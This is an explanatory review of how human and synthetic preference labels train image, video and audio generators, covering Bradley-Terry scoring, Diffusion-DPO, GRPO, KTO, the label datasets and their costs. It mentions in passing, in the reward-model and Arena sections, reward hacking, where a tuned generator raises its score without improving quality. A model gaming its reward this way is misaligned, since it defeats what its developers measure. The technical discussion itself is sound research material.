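# Scarce preference data in aligning generative models: synthetic pairs, adversarial sampling and small human label budgets

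## How preference labels are used to train image, video and audio generators

Preference tuning is a late stage of training in which developers adjust a generative model towards outputs that people like. It comes after pretraining, a much longer stage in which an image generator learns to produce pictures by imitating a vast number of captioned pictures from the web. Pretraining makes the output plausible, but many of those pictures are dull, badly framed or wrongly captioned, and the model learns to imitate them too. So developers show people two outputs for the same prompt, record which one they prefer, and train the model on the answers. Developers of video and speech generators do the same with clips and recordings. Each judgement takes a person's time, and the number of human judgements a method may use is called its label budget.

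*Visual Generation in the New Era* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed ten technical reports on leading image generators from April 2025 to April 2026. It found that all ten systems finish training with some form of reinforcement learning, usually a combination of the algorithms DPO and GRPO. Both need a signal about which outputs are better.

### From noise to a picture

A diffusion model makes an image by removing noise. During training, a program takes a clean image, picks a noise level at random and mixes in that much random noise:

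noisy image = a × clean image + b × noise

At low noise levels a is close to 1 and b is close to 0, and at the highest level a is close to 0 and b is close to 1. The network receives the noisy image, the noise level and the caption (as a list of numbers from a text encoder), and predicts the noise. The denoising error is the squared difference between the predicted noise and the real noise, and training reduces it. Most systems work on a compressed version of the image to save computation.

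To generate an output, the program starts from pure noise. The network predicts the noise, guided by the prompt, and a sampler removes a little of it. This repeats for tens of steps, with the early steps mostly determining the layout and the later ones the detail. Newer models such as Stable Diffusion 3 and Qwen-Image use a related method called flow matching, in which the network predicts the direction of travel along a straight line between image and noise. Much of the research on preference labels still uses two older diffusion models, Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL.

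This design makes it hard to compute how probable a given picture is under a diffusion model, because many different denoising paths could have ended in that picture. With a language model, the probability of a sentence can be computed by multiplying the probabilities of its words.

### Pairs and the Bradley-Terry model

A preference pair consists of two outputs for the same prompt and a label that marks one of them as better. *Pick-a-Pic* (2023), a well-known open dataset of image preferences, comes from a web app in which a user writes a caption, receives two images and picks one or declares a tie. After a pick, the app replaces the rejected image with a new one and the user chooses again. The dataset records who made each choice, so researchers can study how much tastes differ. For example, *Personalize at Test Time* (2026) fits and tests personal preferences for the 631 users with the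 most pairs.

A comparison gives an order but no score. To get from one to the other, most work in this field relies on the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. It gives every output a score r and turns the difference between two scores into a probability:

P(A beats B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(u) = 1 / (1 + e^(−u))

Suppose image A has a score of 2 and image B a score of 1. The difference is 1 and σ(1) is about 0.73, so the model predicts that A will win 73 out of 100 comparisons. Scores of 12 and 11 would give the same prediction, since only the difference counts. A difference of 3 gives 95 wins out of 100, and equal scores give 50.

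Training fits the scores to people's choices. The loss for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual choice. In a comparison where the model gives A a 73% chance of being picked, the loss is 0.31 if the person picks A, and training widens the gap between the scores with a gradient of size 0.27. If the person picks B, the loss is 1.31 and training narrows the gap with a gradient of size 0.73. These updates balance when people pick A 73% of the time, so the fitted probabilities settle at the human win rates. The less expected choice, B, moves the scores almost three times as far as A does, which helps if the label is right but hurts if the annotator misclicked.

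The model also cannot distinguish a picture that half the annotators love and half dislike from one that leaves them all indifferent, because it gives each output a single score.

### Training a reward model and optimising against it

The older way to use the pairs goes through a reward model, a network that takes a prompt and an output and returns a score. Developers train it on human pairs with the Bradley-Terry loss. After that it can score any number of outputs that nobody has looked at, and the generator trains against those scores. Lai, Song and colleagues (2025), in *The Principles of Diffusion Models*, give the usual objective, which has two parts:

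maximise: average reward − β × distance from the reference model

The reference model is a frozen copy of the generator from before tuning, and the distance is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. A large β leaves the generator almost unchanged, while a small β lets tuning focus on reward, which reduces variety and makes reward hacking more likely, where the score rises but quality does not.

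Developers can maximise the reward in several ways. If the reward model is differentiable, they can pass its gradients back through the generator, which *SoliReward* (2025) calls reward feedback learning. Otherwise, they can treat each denoising step as an action, give a reward only for the finished image, and apply reinforcement learning.

Group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO) is a reinforcement learning method adopted from language models. For each prompt, the generator makes a group of outputs and the reward model scores them. The algorithm then calculates each output's advantage by subtracting the group average from its score and dividing by the group's standard deviation. For example, if four images score 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, the average is 0.5 and the standard deviation is about 0.22, so their advantages are −1.34, −0.45, +0.45 and +1.34. Training makes the denoising steps behind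 the two better images more likely and those behind the other two less likely, with a cap on the size of each update. GRPO uses the group average in place of the second network that older methods needed to estimate the expected reward for a prompt. If all four images score about the same, there is very little to learn from the group.

GRPO needs the outputs in a group to differ, and it needs a probability for each step. Flow-matching models normally provide neither, because their sampling is deterministic once the starting noise is fixed. *Flow-GRPO* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) provides both by adding a little randomness at every step without changing the overall distribution of images. It also reduces computation by sampling with 10 steps in training, compared with 40 in normal use. On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, it raised accuracy on GenEval, a test of object counts, colours and positions,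 from 63% to 95%.

That impressive result involved no preference labels. The reward came from an object detector and a set of rules. Human judgement entered only in a separate experiment, where the reward was PickScore, a model trained on people's choices between images. In that experiment, measured image quality held up even without the KL penalty, but the images became far less varied. GRPO therefore uses human labels indirectly, through whatever reward model the developers choose, and the quality of that model matters a great deal.

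The approach has spread fast, with over 200 papers since mid-2025 on images, video, speech and 3D objects (Liu, He and Li, 2026, *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models*). *A Survey of Flow Matching in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites F5R-TTS, a text-to-speech system whose developers recast its fixed outputs as probability distributions so that they could apply GRPO.

### Training on the pairs directly

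Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which language-model researchers introduced in 2023, does away with the reward model. The trick is algebraic. The objective above, reward minus β times the distance, has an exact solution: multiply the reference model's probability for each output by e^(reward/β), then rescale so that everything sums to one. Read in the other direction, the formula assigns a reward to any tuned model:

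implied reward = β × log(tuned probability / reference probability) + a constant for the prompt

The two images in a pair share a prompt, so subtracting one reward from the other cancels the constant. Putting this difference into the Bradley-Terry formula gives a loss that trains the generator directly on the pairs.

For diffusion models there is still the problem that nobody can cheaply compute the probability of a finished picture. Diffusion-DPO, the version for diffusion models, works with the denoising path instead. The log-probability of a path is a sum over its steps, and for each step the comparison between tuned and reference model comes down to a comparison of their denoising errors. A path may have a thousand steps, so training picks one at random for each pair; Lai and colleagues show that this minimises an upper bound on the loss one would really like to minimise. With constant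 factors folded into β, the loss for one pair is:

loss = −log σ( −β × [ (E(w) − R(w)) − (E(l) − R(l)) ] )

Here w is the preferred image (the winner) and l the rejected one (the loser), each with noise added at the same randomly chosen level.

- E(w) and E(l) are the denoising errors of the model in training on the two noisy images.
- R(w) and R(l) are the errors of the frozen reference copy on the same two images.
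- E(w) − R(w) should become negative: the model should denoise the preferred image better than the reference does. *Reg-DPO* (2025), a paper on video, calls this the win gap.
- E(l) − R(l), the lose gap, should become positive: the model should denoise the rejected image worse than the reference does.
- β sets how sharply the loss reacts to the difference between the gaps.

At the start of training, the model and the reference are identical, so both gaps are zero and the loss is −log 0.5, or 0.69. Suppose β is 2,500, a typical size for these models, and that later the win gap is −0.0004 and the lose gap is +0.0002. The bracket is then −0.0006, the value inside σ is 1.5, and the loss falls to 0.20.

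Suppose instead that the error on the preferred image has risen by 0.0002 and the error on the rejected image by 0.0008. The bracket is again −0.0006 and the loss again 0.20, even though the model has become worse at both images. In *Diffusion-SDPO*, Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025) saw this happen when they tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 with the standard loss. Both errors rose while the margin between them widened as intended. Their method reduces the rejected image's contribution to each update just enough that, to a first approximation, the error on the preferred image cannot rise. *Japanese Handwriting Generation Based on Human Preference Feedback Using Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) uses a simpler safeguard, which adds the ordinary denoising loss on the preferred images to the Diffusion-DPO loss.

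The same formula works for flow matching if errors in the predicted direction of travel replace errors in the predicted noise. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) derive this version in *Linear-DPO*. They describe the loss as ordinary fine-tuning towards the winner and away from the loser, with a weight that shrinks as the model learns to separate the pair. They think the weight shrinks too early for images, where fine detail needs many small updates, so they replace it with one that shrinks more gradually.

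DPO usually trains offline, on pairs fixed before training starts, while GRPO scores new outputs as the generator changes. This makes DPO simpler to run. *Video Generation Models* (2026) attributes DPO's appeal for video to the difficulty of training good video reward models. *Reinforcement Learning-driven Diffusion Models* (2026) lists Stable Diffusion 3 for images and MovieGen, HunyuanVideo and Wan for video among the large systems that have used DPO or a reward-model method.

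The loss does not require the label to come from a person. *Debiased DPO for Diffusion Models* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) rewrites Diffusion-DPO as a yes-or-no classification problem, in which the task is to predict which of two images, given in no particular order, the label favours. A reward model or another machine judge can supply a synthetic label, which can be a probability such as 0.8 instead of a yes or no.

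### Labels without pairs

Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO) uses simpler labels than methods that compare pairs of outputs. Each output is labelled "good" or "bad" on its own, which is the kind of feedback websites already collect as likes and dislikes.

KTO is named after the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who argued that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point. *Aligning Diffusion Models by Optimizing Human Utility* (Li, Kallidromitis and colleagues, 2024) adapts KTO to image generators as Diffusion-KTO. The method starts from the same implied reward as DPO, computed at a single denoising step. It then subtracts a reference point, an estimate of how far the tuned model has drifted from the reference model on unrelated examples. It multiplies the result by +1 for a good image and −1 for a bad one, and applies a utility function to get the quantity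 that training maximises. An S-shaped utility function worked best of those tested. It flattens out at both ends, so images that the model already handles very well or very badly have little effect on training.

The researchers used Stable Diffusion 1.5 and the second version of the Pick-a-Pic dataset. They split the pairs into single images and counted an image as good if any user had ever preferred it and as bad otherwise, which gave 237,530 good images and 690,538 bad ones. Human raters preferred the resulting model to the released Diffusion-DPO model. This is decent evidence that training doesn't need pairs, but weaker evidence that likes and dislikes from the web would work as well, because every label here came from a choice between two images.

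Automatic comparisons with Diffusion-DPO also favor Diffusion-KTO, but the margin depends heavily on which score is used. Diffusion-KTO won 78.4% of the time according to ImageReward, 61.8% according to PickScore and 51.6% according to HPSv2.

### The automatic scores

Seven automatic measures come up again and again in this literature.

| Score | What it measures | Trained on human preferences? |
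|---|---|---|
| PickScore | How likely people are to prefer an image for a given prompt | Yes, on Pick-a-Pic |
| HPSv2 | The same, from a different collection of human choices | Yes |
| HPSv3 | Successor to HPSv2, built on a larger model that reads both images and text | Yes |
| ImageReward | Overall preference for an image given its prompt | Yes, on annotators' rankings |
| CLIPScore | How well an image matches its caption, according to the image-text network CLIP | No, CLIP learned from captioned web images |
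| FID | How far a whole set of generated images differs statistically from a set of real ones (lower is better) | No |
| VBench | Video quality along separate dimensions, such as smooth motion and a consistent subject | Not as a whole; it combines existing vision models |

Metrics that score single images can label a pair, unlike FID, which compares sets of images. Researchers use these metrics both to train generators and to evaluate them. *Follow-Your-Preference++* (2026), for example, compares CLIP, ImageReward, PickScore, HPSv2 and HPSv3 as reward models for inpainting, which fills in a missing part of a picture. PickScore was trained on Pick-a-Pic, so it is not a fully independent measure of a generator that was also trained on Pick-a-Pic.

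### Two meanings of "adversarial"

The word "adversarial" has two unrelated uses here. In the older one, a generator competes with a discriminator, a second network that learns to tell the generator's output from a set of example images. The generator improves by producing images that the discriminator mistakes for examples. An adversarial reward uses the discriminator's output as the reward in tuning. According to Wu and colleagues, the developers of LongCat-Image took a similar approach, using a detector of AI-generated images, which they had built to clean their training data, as an opponent during reinforcement learning.

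The other use describes a contest in which two generative models answer the same input and a human annotator picks the winner. This method, model adversarial sampling, produces an ordinary preference pair with a human label.

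## Why human preference labels for media are expensive

People have recorded millions of choices between generated images, but far fewer between generated videos or audio clips, partly because these take time to play. Labels for all three are also expensive because annotators need training and often disagree, and because the labels lose value when a better generator comes out.

### The main datasets

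The labels in *Pick-a-Pic* came from unpaid users, who arrived from Twitter, Facebook, Discord and Reddit to make pictures for themselves. In all, 6,394 users made 968,965 choices, about 150 each. The team still had to police these free labels, so it required a Gmail or Discord login, limited how many choices each user could make, and banned people who judged implausibly fast or ran several copies of the app at once. In the second version of the dataset, 851,293 pairs have a winner, as He, Fu and colleagues (2026) report in *SAIL*.

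Xu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *ImageReward*, hired annotators through a professional company. Each annotator categorized a prompt, rated each of its four to nine images for match with the prompt, fidelity and overall quality, marked defects such as malformed bodies, and then ranked the images. Inspectors checked every annotation and reassigned invalid ones to someone else. After two months the team had valid annotations for 8,878 of its 10,000 prompts, which gave 136,892 pairs.

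The Human Preference Dataset (HPD) series, the source of the HPS scores, is larger. Its second version, HPDv2, contains 798,000 choices. For the third, HPDv3, Ma, Shui and colleagues (*HPSv3*, 2025) gathered 1.17 million comparisons. For most kinds of pair, 9 to 19 annotators judged each one. The rest came from Midjourney, a commercial image generator whose users pick a favourite from four images. A company with a popular product gets such labels as a by-product of its business, which outsiders can hardly match.

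Organised volunteers can work quickly. Hugging Face's *Open Preference Dataset for Text-to-Image Generation by the 🤗 Community* (2024) describes how more than 250 people gave over 30,000 responses on 10,000 pairs in less than two weeks. The binarized version, where every pair has one winner and one loser, contains 7,459 pairs (Bansal, Srivastava and Karande, *Seeing Through Preferences*, 2026), or about one usable pair for every four responses.

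Preference data is much scarcer for video than for images. In *ViPO*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared their machine-labelled data with existing open preference datasets, five of images and only one of video. The video set, VideoDPO, has 10,000 pairs, while the image set HPDv3 has 117 times as many. The comparison does not separate human labels from machine ones. Other video datasets contain ratings of single clips instead of choices between two. In *Aligning Human Sense*, Zhai, Cheng and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model on one of these, Video-Bench, which has 8,799 videos. They also mention a large set of human ratings behind an automatic scorer called VideoScore, so some human judgements of video do exist.

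Preference data is scarcer for some audio tasks than for others. Researchers have tuned music generators on human feedback, but Zhou, Liu and Cao, in *Advancing Audio-Based Text Generation with Imbalanced Preference Optimization*, knew of no open preference dataset for tasks that turn audio into text, such as translating speech or captioning sounds. Their speech translation experiments with human annotators used 100 to 400 judgements.

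| Medium | Dataset | Size | Who judged | Task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images | ImageReward | 136,892 pairs | Annotators from a professional company | Rank four to nine images |
| Images | HPDv2 | 798,000 choices | Recruited annotators | Choose between images |
| Images | Pick-a-Pic v2 | 851,293 pairs, without ties | Unpaid users of a web app | Pick one of two images or declare a tie |
| Images | HPDv3 | 1.17 million comparisons | 9 to 19 annotators per pair, plus Midjourney users | Pick one of two images (Midjourney: one of four) |
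| Images | Open Image Preferences | 7,459 pairs | Over 250 volunteers | Pick one of two images, "both good" or "both bad" |
| Video | Video-Bench | 8,799 videos | Four annotators per video | Rate one video on nine dimensions |
| Audio to text | Speech translation labels of Zhou and colleagues | 100 to 400 judgements per experiment | Human annotators | Pick the better of two models' outputs |

### Watching and listening

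An annotator can take in two images at a glance. Ma and colleagues reported that people took 9.56 and 5.74 seconds on average for two sample tasks. The fastest answered in under a second and the slowest took about 23. But as Zhou and colleagues point out, listeners have to hear a recording to the end, and may play it several times so they don't forget what they heard.

Suppose the task is to compare two ten-second clips. Playing each one once takes 20 seconds. For a dataset the size of ImageReward, the playing time alone comes to:

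137,000 comparisons × 20 seconds = 2,740,000 seconds, or about 760 hours

Playing every clip once takes about 760 hours, or 19 weeks of full-time work, not including the time annotators spend deciding on an answer. Playing every clip twice takes about 1,520 hours.

Ranking clips instead of comparing them in separate pairs would reduce the playing time. ImageReward has about 15 pairs per prompt, as many as a ranking of six images yields if there are no ties. Six ten-second clips play in one minute, so each of the 15 pairs would take 4 seconds of playing time instead of 20, and the whole dataset would take about 150 hours. But the annotator would have to keep six clips in mind at once, so replays would probably use up much of the time saved.

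Pay rates are harder to find than labelling times. Xu and colleagues mention only "wages at legal market prices". At an assumed $15 an hour, 760 hours of labelling would cost $11,400, which is not much for a company that trains video models. The cost becomes substantial when each pair needs several judges, the judges need special skills, or all the labelling has to be redone for the next model.

### Finding people who can judge

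Ma and colleagues had 20 professional artists label 600 image pairs. To work on HPDv3, candidates then had to answer correctly on at least 16 of 20 pairs drawn from that set. A candidate who guesses has about a 0.6% chance of passing. But a careful candidate who answers 80% of pairs correctly still fails more than a third of the time, because 16 out of 20 is that person's average score. A test strict enough to keep guessers out therefore turns away many capable people, so recruiters have to test more candidates than they hire. Xu and colleagues gave applicants written instructions and examples to study, then tested them and rejected those who often disagreed with the researchers and the other annotators. Of the people they hired, 95.8% had at least a college-level education.

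Some labeling tasks require knowledge that annotators can't learn in a short course. To compare two English translations of a Chinese recording, an annotator must understand both languages. Zhou and colleagues tested their method on speech in 15 languages, but their results with human annotators cover only German, French and Chinese. For the full set of 15, they used the language model GPT-4 as the annotator. GPT-4 could not process the audio, so it worked from written transcripts, and this approach therefore works only for datasets that already include them.

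When people make images for their own pleasure, the person who wrote the prompt is the best judge of the results. *Pick-a-Pic* asked friends and colleagues to predict which image the original user had chosen. They scored 68.0%, compared with 56.8% for random guessing (which is above 50% because a guess of "tie" earns a full point when right and half a point when wrong). The judges knew the prompt, but prompts leave out much of what the user had in mind. Hired annotators have the same disadvantage, so paid labels can reflect what users want less faithfully than the users' own choices do.

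### Disagreement and ties

Two of ImageReward's annotators picked the same image 65.3% of the time, and two of the researchers did so 71.2% of the time. Choosing at random would produce 50% agreement.

A simple model helps to translate these figures into costs. Suppose every annotator gives the majority's answer with probability p, independently of the others. Then two annotators agree with this probability:

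P(agreement) = p² + (1 − p)²

An agreement of 65.3% corresponds to a p of about 0.78, so more than one vote in five goes against the majority. Taking the most popular answer from several people helps, but with diminishing returns. That answer matches the majority view 87% of the time with three votes, 92% with five and 97% with nine. With nine votes per pair, the 760 hours of playing time in the example above become about 6,850. These percentages would hold only if all pairs were equally hard. In practice, an obvious pair needs fewer votes and a close one needs more.

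Even image preference labels are expensive, because several people vote on each pair. If nine people spend six seconds each on an HPDv3 pair, it takes 54 seconds of work. Ma and colleagues trained their model on 652,000 pairs from this process, which at that rate would take about 9,800 hours, or roughly five years of full-time work for one person. This estimate is rough because it relies on the two published timings. It also leaves out the pairs that annotators labelled but the team discarded for having a confidence below 95%.

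Annotators agreed more on HPDv3 than on its predecessor, at 76.5% against 59.9% on the team's measure of convergence. This may be because of better annotators or easier comparisons. HPDv3 includes carefully selected photographs and images from generators as old as Stable Diffusion 1.1, and most people would find it easy to choose between the two.

Collecting more votes sometimes can't establish a correct label, because people's tastes differ. In *When Preferences Diverge*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) showed 25 people a pair of images from Pick-a-Pic with the prompt "A human girl who used to be a cat, fantasy illustration". Eighteen preferred the left-hand image, but the dataset records the right-hand one as the winner, so a model trained on this pair learns the preference of the other seven. In another pair, for a prompt about the Titanic sinking into a glass of water, the researchers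 considered the recorded winner a clear mistake.

To measure the effect of such labels, Zhang and colleagues randomly reversed some of the labels in Pick-a-Pic v2 and then trained two older models on them with Diffusion-DPO. Stable Diffusion 1.5 reached an ImageReward score of 0.16 with the original labels, 0.05 with 10% reversed, 0.00 with 20%, and −0.05 with 30%. The team estimates that reversing 20% erased about half of the gain from training. SDXL's score fell from 0.87 to 0.70 at 20%. Real disagreement probably has a different effect, since it clusters on difficult pairs, while these reversals affected easy and difficult pairs alike. Still, the experiment shows that Diffusion-DPO has little protection against bad labels, so a developer who spends less on annotators may end up with a worse model.

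A tie takes as long to judge as any other pair, but Diffusion-DPO cannot train on it because the loss needs a winner and a loser. He and colleagues dropped the 12% of pairs in Pick-a-Pic v2 that were ties. Reward models can make some use of ties. PickScore's training treats a tie as a pair in which each image should have a 50% chance of winning. Forbidding ties would not solve the problem. The *Pick-a-Pic* team tested showing two or four images without a tie option, but users were more engaged and agreed more often when they saw two images and could declare a tie.

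### Labels go out of date

A preference label records a judgement about two particular outputs, and the models that generated them are soon obsolete. For example, a pair in which the loser has a mangled hand is of little use to a newer model that draws hands well. The images in Pick-a-Pic come from Stable Diffusion 2.1, Dreamlike Photoreal 2.0 and variants of SDXL, at resolutions of 512 to 768 pixels. Open Image Preferences, which followed a year and a half later, compares two much stronger models, FLUX.1-dev and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large. Cheng Xian, Li and colleagues (2025) warn in *Free Lunch Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models without Preference Image Pairs* that moving from Stable Diffusion 1.5 to 3.0 may require a fresh round of labelling.

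Ma and colleagues provide some evidence on how fast this happens. They trained the same kind of reward model on different datasets and tested how often it predicted human choices in HPDv3, which includes images from newer generators. Accuracy was 66.6% after training on HPDv2, 64.9% on Pick-a-Pic and 63.4% on ImageReward. Their full model, trained on HPDv3 and samples from the older sets, reached 76.9%.

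The full model had more training data, which would help on any test. But it beat the best of the other three versions by 10.3 points on HPDv3 and by only 1.3 to 3.1 points on the older test sets. This difference is consistent with labels becoming outdated, but also with a model doing best on choices made by the annotators whose labels it was trained on. The experiment cannot separate the two explanations.

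Labels can become outdated during a training run. He et al. point out that the preference dataset stays fixed while the generator keeps changing, so the pairs resemble its current output less and less. Fresh human labels would fix this, but annotators would have to be available throughout training.

### One vote for several qualities

A user might ask for five trees and get two images, a beautiful one with four trees and a dull one with five. If the user picks the beautiful one, the label records only that it was better overall. Diffusion-DPO then trains the generator towards the whole image, including the wrong number of trees.

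Li and colleagues consider such conflicts the main obstacle to using larger preference datasets well. They argue that in the existing open datasets, many winners look better than the losers but match the prompt less well. PickScore seems to have learned this bias from its training data. When the *Pick-a-Pic* team compared it with CLIP, PickScore often scored the more attractive image higher, sometimes at the expense of matching the prompt.

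Clear instructions can tell annotators how to weigh one quality against another, but these instructions differ between projects. ImageReward's annotators had written rules for common conflicts, such as choosing the less toxic image even if the other matched the prompt better. HPDv3's annotators had no fixed standard, and their guidelines told them to weigh detail, artistry and other qualities together rather than judge by the match with the text alone. A developer who merges the two datasets to get more labels therefore combines labels based on different definitions of "better".

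The alternative is to ask about each quality separately. Zhai and colleagues favour this for video, where a single score hides trade-offs such as the one between natural-looking images and consistency over time. In Video-Bench, four annotators rate every video on nine dimensions, five for how well it matches the prompt and four for video quality. That makes 36 ratings per video, or almost 317,000 for 8,799 videos.

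## The case for more human votes, and the case for fewer and better ones

Researchers who want to keep people as judges disagree about how to spend a limited budget. Some look for cheap ways to collect many more votes, mostly from the public. Others think most pairs in the existing datasets do little to improve a generator, or even harm it, and would rather train on a small selection.

### Five million votes from a public leaderboard

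On the website Arena, users write a prompt, see images from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The company behind the site uses these votes to rank image generators. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (Ban, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) describes how its researchers have also used the votes for training. They took votes cast from April 2025 to June 2026 on more than 100 generators and removed careless voters and poor prompts. About 5 million votes remained, roughly five times as many as in Pick-a-Pic.

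The reward model starts from Qwen3.6-27B, a 27-billion-parameter model that reads text and images. One added layer turns its internal state into a score, and the Bradley-Terry loss fits the scores to the votes. Training makes only one pass through the votes. It slightly varies the brightness and colour of each image and adds faint noise, so that the score depends less on such details.

Each training example is a single vote by a single user, whereas HPDv3 asked 9 to 19 annotators about most pairs. Single votes are noisy, but a reward model can average over many of them. Suppose 80% of people prefer image A to image B, and a fifth of all votes are accidentally reversed. A's share of the recorded votes is then:

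0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68

When some voters make mistakes, the better image still wins, but by a smaller margin, so a reward model trained on enough votes will rank the two images correctly. This works only if the mistakes are unrelated to the images. If hurried voters tend to pick the brighter picture, more votes from them will train the reward model to score bright pictures higher.

Ban and colleagues then tuned two strong open generators with reinforcement learning, using 10,000 prompts from Arena users. They added automated checks that each image matched its prompt, because training on the vote-based score alone led to reward hacking. They entered the tuned models on the leaderboard, where users judged them without knowing which model was which.

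| Generator | Arena score before tuning | Arena score after tuning |
|---|---|---|
| FLUX.2-dev | 1,133 ± 14 | 1,202 ± 13 |
| Ideogram-4 | 1,204 ± 4 | 1,224 ± 13 |

Arena scores use the Elo scale, which is the Bradley-Terry model in other units. A 400-point lead means odds of ten to one, so FLUX.2-dev's 69-point gain means the tuned version should beat the original about 60% of the time. For Ideogram-4 it is about 53%, and the two ranges in the table nearly overlap. That smaller gain still put the tuned Ideogram-4 ahead of every other open model on the leaderboard in September 2026, though the best closed model scored 1,261.

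Blind votes from real users are better evidence than the automatic scores used in most of this literature. But the leaderboard draws on the same public whose votes trained the reward model, which gave the tuned models some advantage. The leaderboard scores also reflect the whole method, including the machine checks, so they can't show how much the 5 million votes contributed.

### What the additional votes buy

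In a separate test, Ban and colleagues saved copies of the reward model at several points in its training and tuned FLUX.2-dev against each copy. They then had the language model Gemini 3.5 Flash compare the tuned generators' outputs with the untuned generator's on 1,000 prompts.

| Votes the reward model had seen | Win rate against untuned FLUX.2-dev |
|---|---|
| About 10,000 | 53.7% |
| About 100,000 | 60.7% |
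| About 500,000 | 61.1% |
| About 5.6 million | 64.2% |

More votes helped at every step, but with steeply diminishing returns. Going from 10,000 to 100,000 votes added 7 points, while the next 5.5 million added 3.5. Each row is a single training run, and the 95% confidence interval for the last figure is 61.7% to 66.6%, so the later gains are not much larger than the noise.

The first row probably understates what 10,000 votes can do. The reward model learned from about a thousand votes per update, so it had made only about ten updates after 10,000 votes. A developer with only 10,000 votes would train on them several times. The table therefore mixes the effect of more votes with the effect of longer training.

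A bigger doubt is that two AI judges disagree about whether the extra votes helped. Ban and colleagues also ran the recipe with PickScore, a reward model trained on fewer than a million choices, in place of their own. When Gemini judged the results, the generator made with their own reward model had the higher win rate, 64.2% against 58.1%. When GPT-5.4 judged them, the PickScore version had the higher win rate, 61.1% against 56.1%, and those two confidence intervals do not overlap. The paper reports no blind human vote between the two versions. Without one, it's unclear whether the extra millions of votes made a better generator or just one that Gemini rates more highly.

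The team is also releasing Arena-T2I-Training, a subset of its training data that contains 1,000 prompts but no votes. Users therefore need a public reward model. With PickScore, the full recipe reached 61.5% on these 1,000 prompts, compared with 62.6% on all 10,000. Outsiders can reproduce most of the PickScore result, but they cannot use the release to study the votes.

Even this project benefited from selecting its data. When Ban and colleagues trained the generator on 100,000 unfiltered prompts instead of the 10,000 that had passed a strict filter, it scored 3.6 points lower. The filter had removed vague one-liners, requests to edit an existing picture and prompts not in English. The team concluded that reinforcement learning is more sensitive to data quality than reward-model training is.

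### Who can get so many votes

Arena, like Midjourney, gets its votes because people come to use the service. Few university groups or young companies have such an audience.

Everyone else has to pay for votes. Karthik, Coskun and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Ranked Preference Optimization for Text-to-Image Generation*, put the price of one comparison at $0.05. At that rate, 5 million votes would cost $250,000, and the buyer would also have to generate up to 10 million images to vote on. With nine votes per pair, as in HPDv3, 5 million pairs would cost $2.25 million. The 100,000 single votes that brought most of the gain in the test above would cost only $5,000, which a small developer could afford. Votes on video would cost more, because at $15 an hour, the time to watch two ten-second clips would alone cost more than $0.08 per vote.

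### Training on a small part of the pairs

The case for fewer pairs rests mainly on experiments with Pick-a-Pic. Wallace et al. (2024) introduced Diffusion-DPO in *Diffusion Model Alignment Using Direct Preference Optimization* and trained SDXL on 851,000 Pick-a-Pic pairs. Later studies use this full set as their baseline.

In *Effective Text-to-Image Alignment with Quality Aware Pair Ranking*, Singh, Khanna and Moturi (2024) developed a quality metric for preference pairs, ranked the pairs by it, and ran Diffusion-DPO on only the top 5.33%, or roughly 50,000 pairs. Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL both did better with this subset than with the full dataset, in measured scores and in a visual comparison. Bansal and colleagues cite the result as a sign that existing datasets contain many redundant and uninformative comparisons.

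Yang et al. (2025) went further in *Automated Filtering of Human Feedback Data for Aligning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*. Their method, FiFA, looks for three things:

- a wide preference margin, meaning that a reward model gives the two images very different scores;
- a prompt of good quality;
- variety among the chosen prompts, so that the selection does not fill up with near-copies of the same request.

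FiFA trained a generator on less than 0.5% of the data (under 5,000 pairs) with 1% of the computing time, and people preferred its images 17% more than those of the model trained on all the data. The raters answered separate questions about overall preference, visual appeal and match with the prompt, and did not know which model had made which image. These human ratings are the best evidence for selection, because a method that selects pairs with a reward model could look good merely because a similar reward model grades the result.

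*Ranking-based Preference Optimization for Diffusion Models from Implicit User Feedback* (2025) cuts the data further, scoring about a million prompt-image combinations from Pick-a-Pic v2 and keeping the top 500 as training examples.

An experiment can show that the choice of pairs matters only if it includes a random selection of the same size, because Diffusion-DPO might do as well on any 50,000 pairs. *EigDiff* (2026), a recent selection method tested on Pick-a-Pic with Stable Diffusion 1.5, includes this control. Its example images mostly favour the selected subset. But for a prompt about a duck in glasses, the model trained on a random subset also drew a plausible duck, while the model trained on the full set did not. Although a few images are weak evidence, they suggest that part of the benefit may come from using less data rather than better data. On ROCO, a collection of medical scans,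 the model trained on the full set scored higher than the one trained on the selected subset.

A more basic problem is that these methods save computing time but not annotators' time. Singh and colleagues could pick the best 5% only because volunteers had already judged the other 95%. FiFA's margin comes from a reward model trained on a large number of human choices. To save labels, a developer would have to choose the pairs before anyone judges them. A reward model could do that, since it can score two images without a human label. But when the two scores are very different, they usually predict the winner, so a human vote adds little. Votes add the most information on pairs whose winner the reward model can't reliably predict, and many of those are near-ties.

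Comparisons between separately collected datasets give no clear answer either. Bansal and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 on three such datasets and averaged the win rates against the untuned model over five automatic scores. With Diffusion-DPO, the win rate was 50.1% for the 7,459 pairs of Open Image Preferences, 52.0% for Pick-a-Pic v2 and 53.5% for HPDv2, so a hundred times as many pairs added 2 or 3 points. With DSPO, a related training method, the order reversed, with 65.6% for Open Image Preferences, 63.4% for Pick-a-Pic v2 and 61.2% for HPDv2. On SDXL, however, Open Image Preferences came last with both methods. The datasets also differ in more than size, because the images in Open Image Preferences come from newer generators.

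### Why close and mislabelled pairs do harm

Suppose 52% of people prefer image A and 48% prefer image B. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the right difference between their scores is log(0.52/0.48), or 0.08, which is close to zero. But the dataset contains only one vote on this pair, for A. The Diffusion-DPO loss on that vote keeps falling as the difference grows, so training keeps pushing the generator towards A and away from B, even though people like B almost as much. The next near-tie may push in the opposite direction. Some of these pushes cancel out, and the rest teach the generator accidental features of the winning images.

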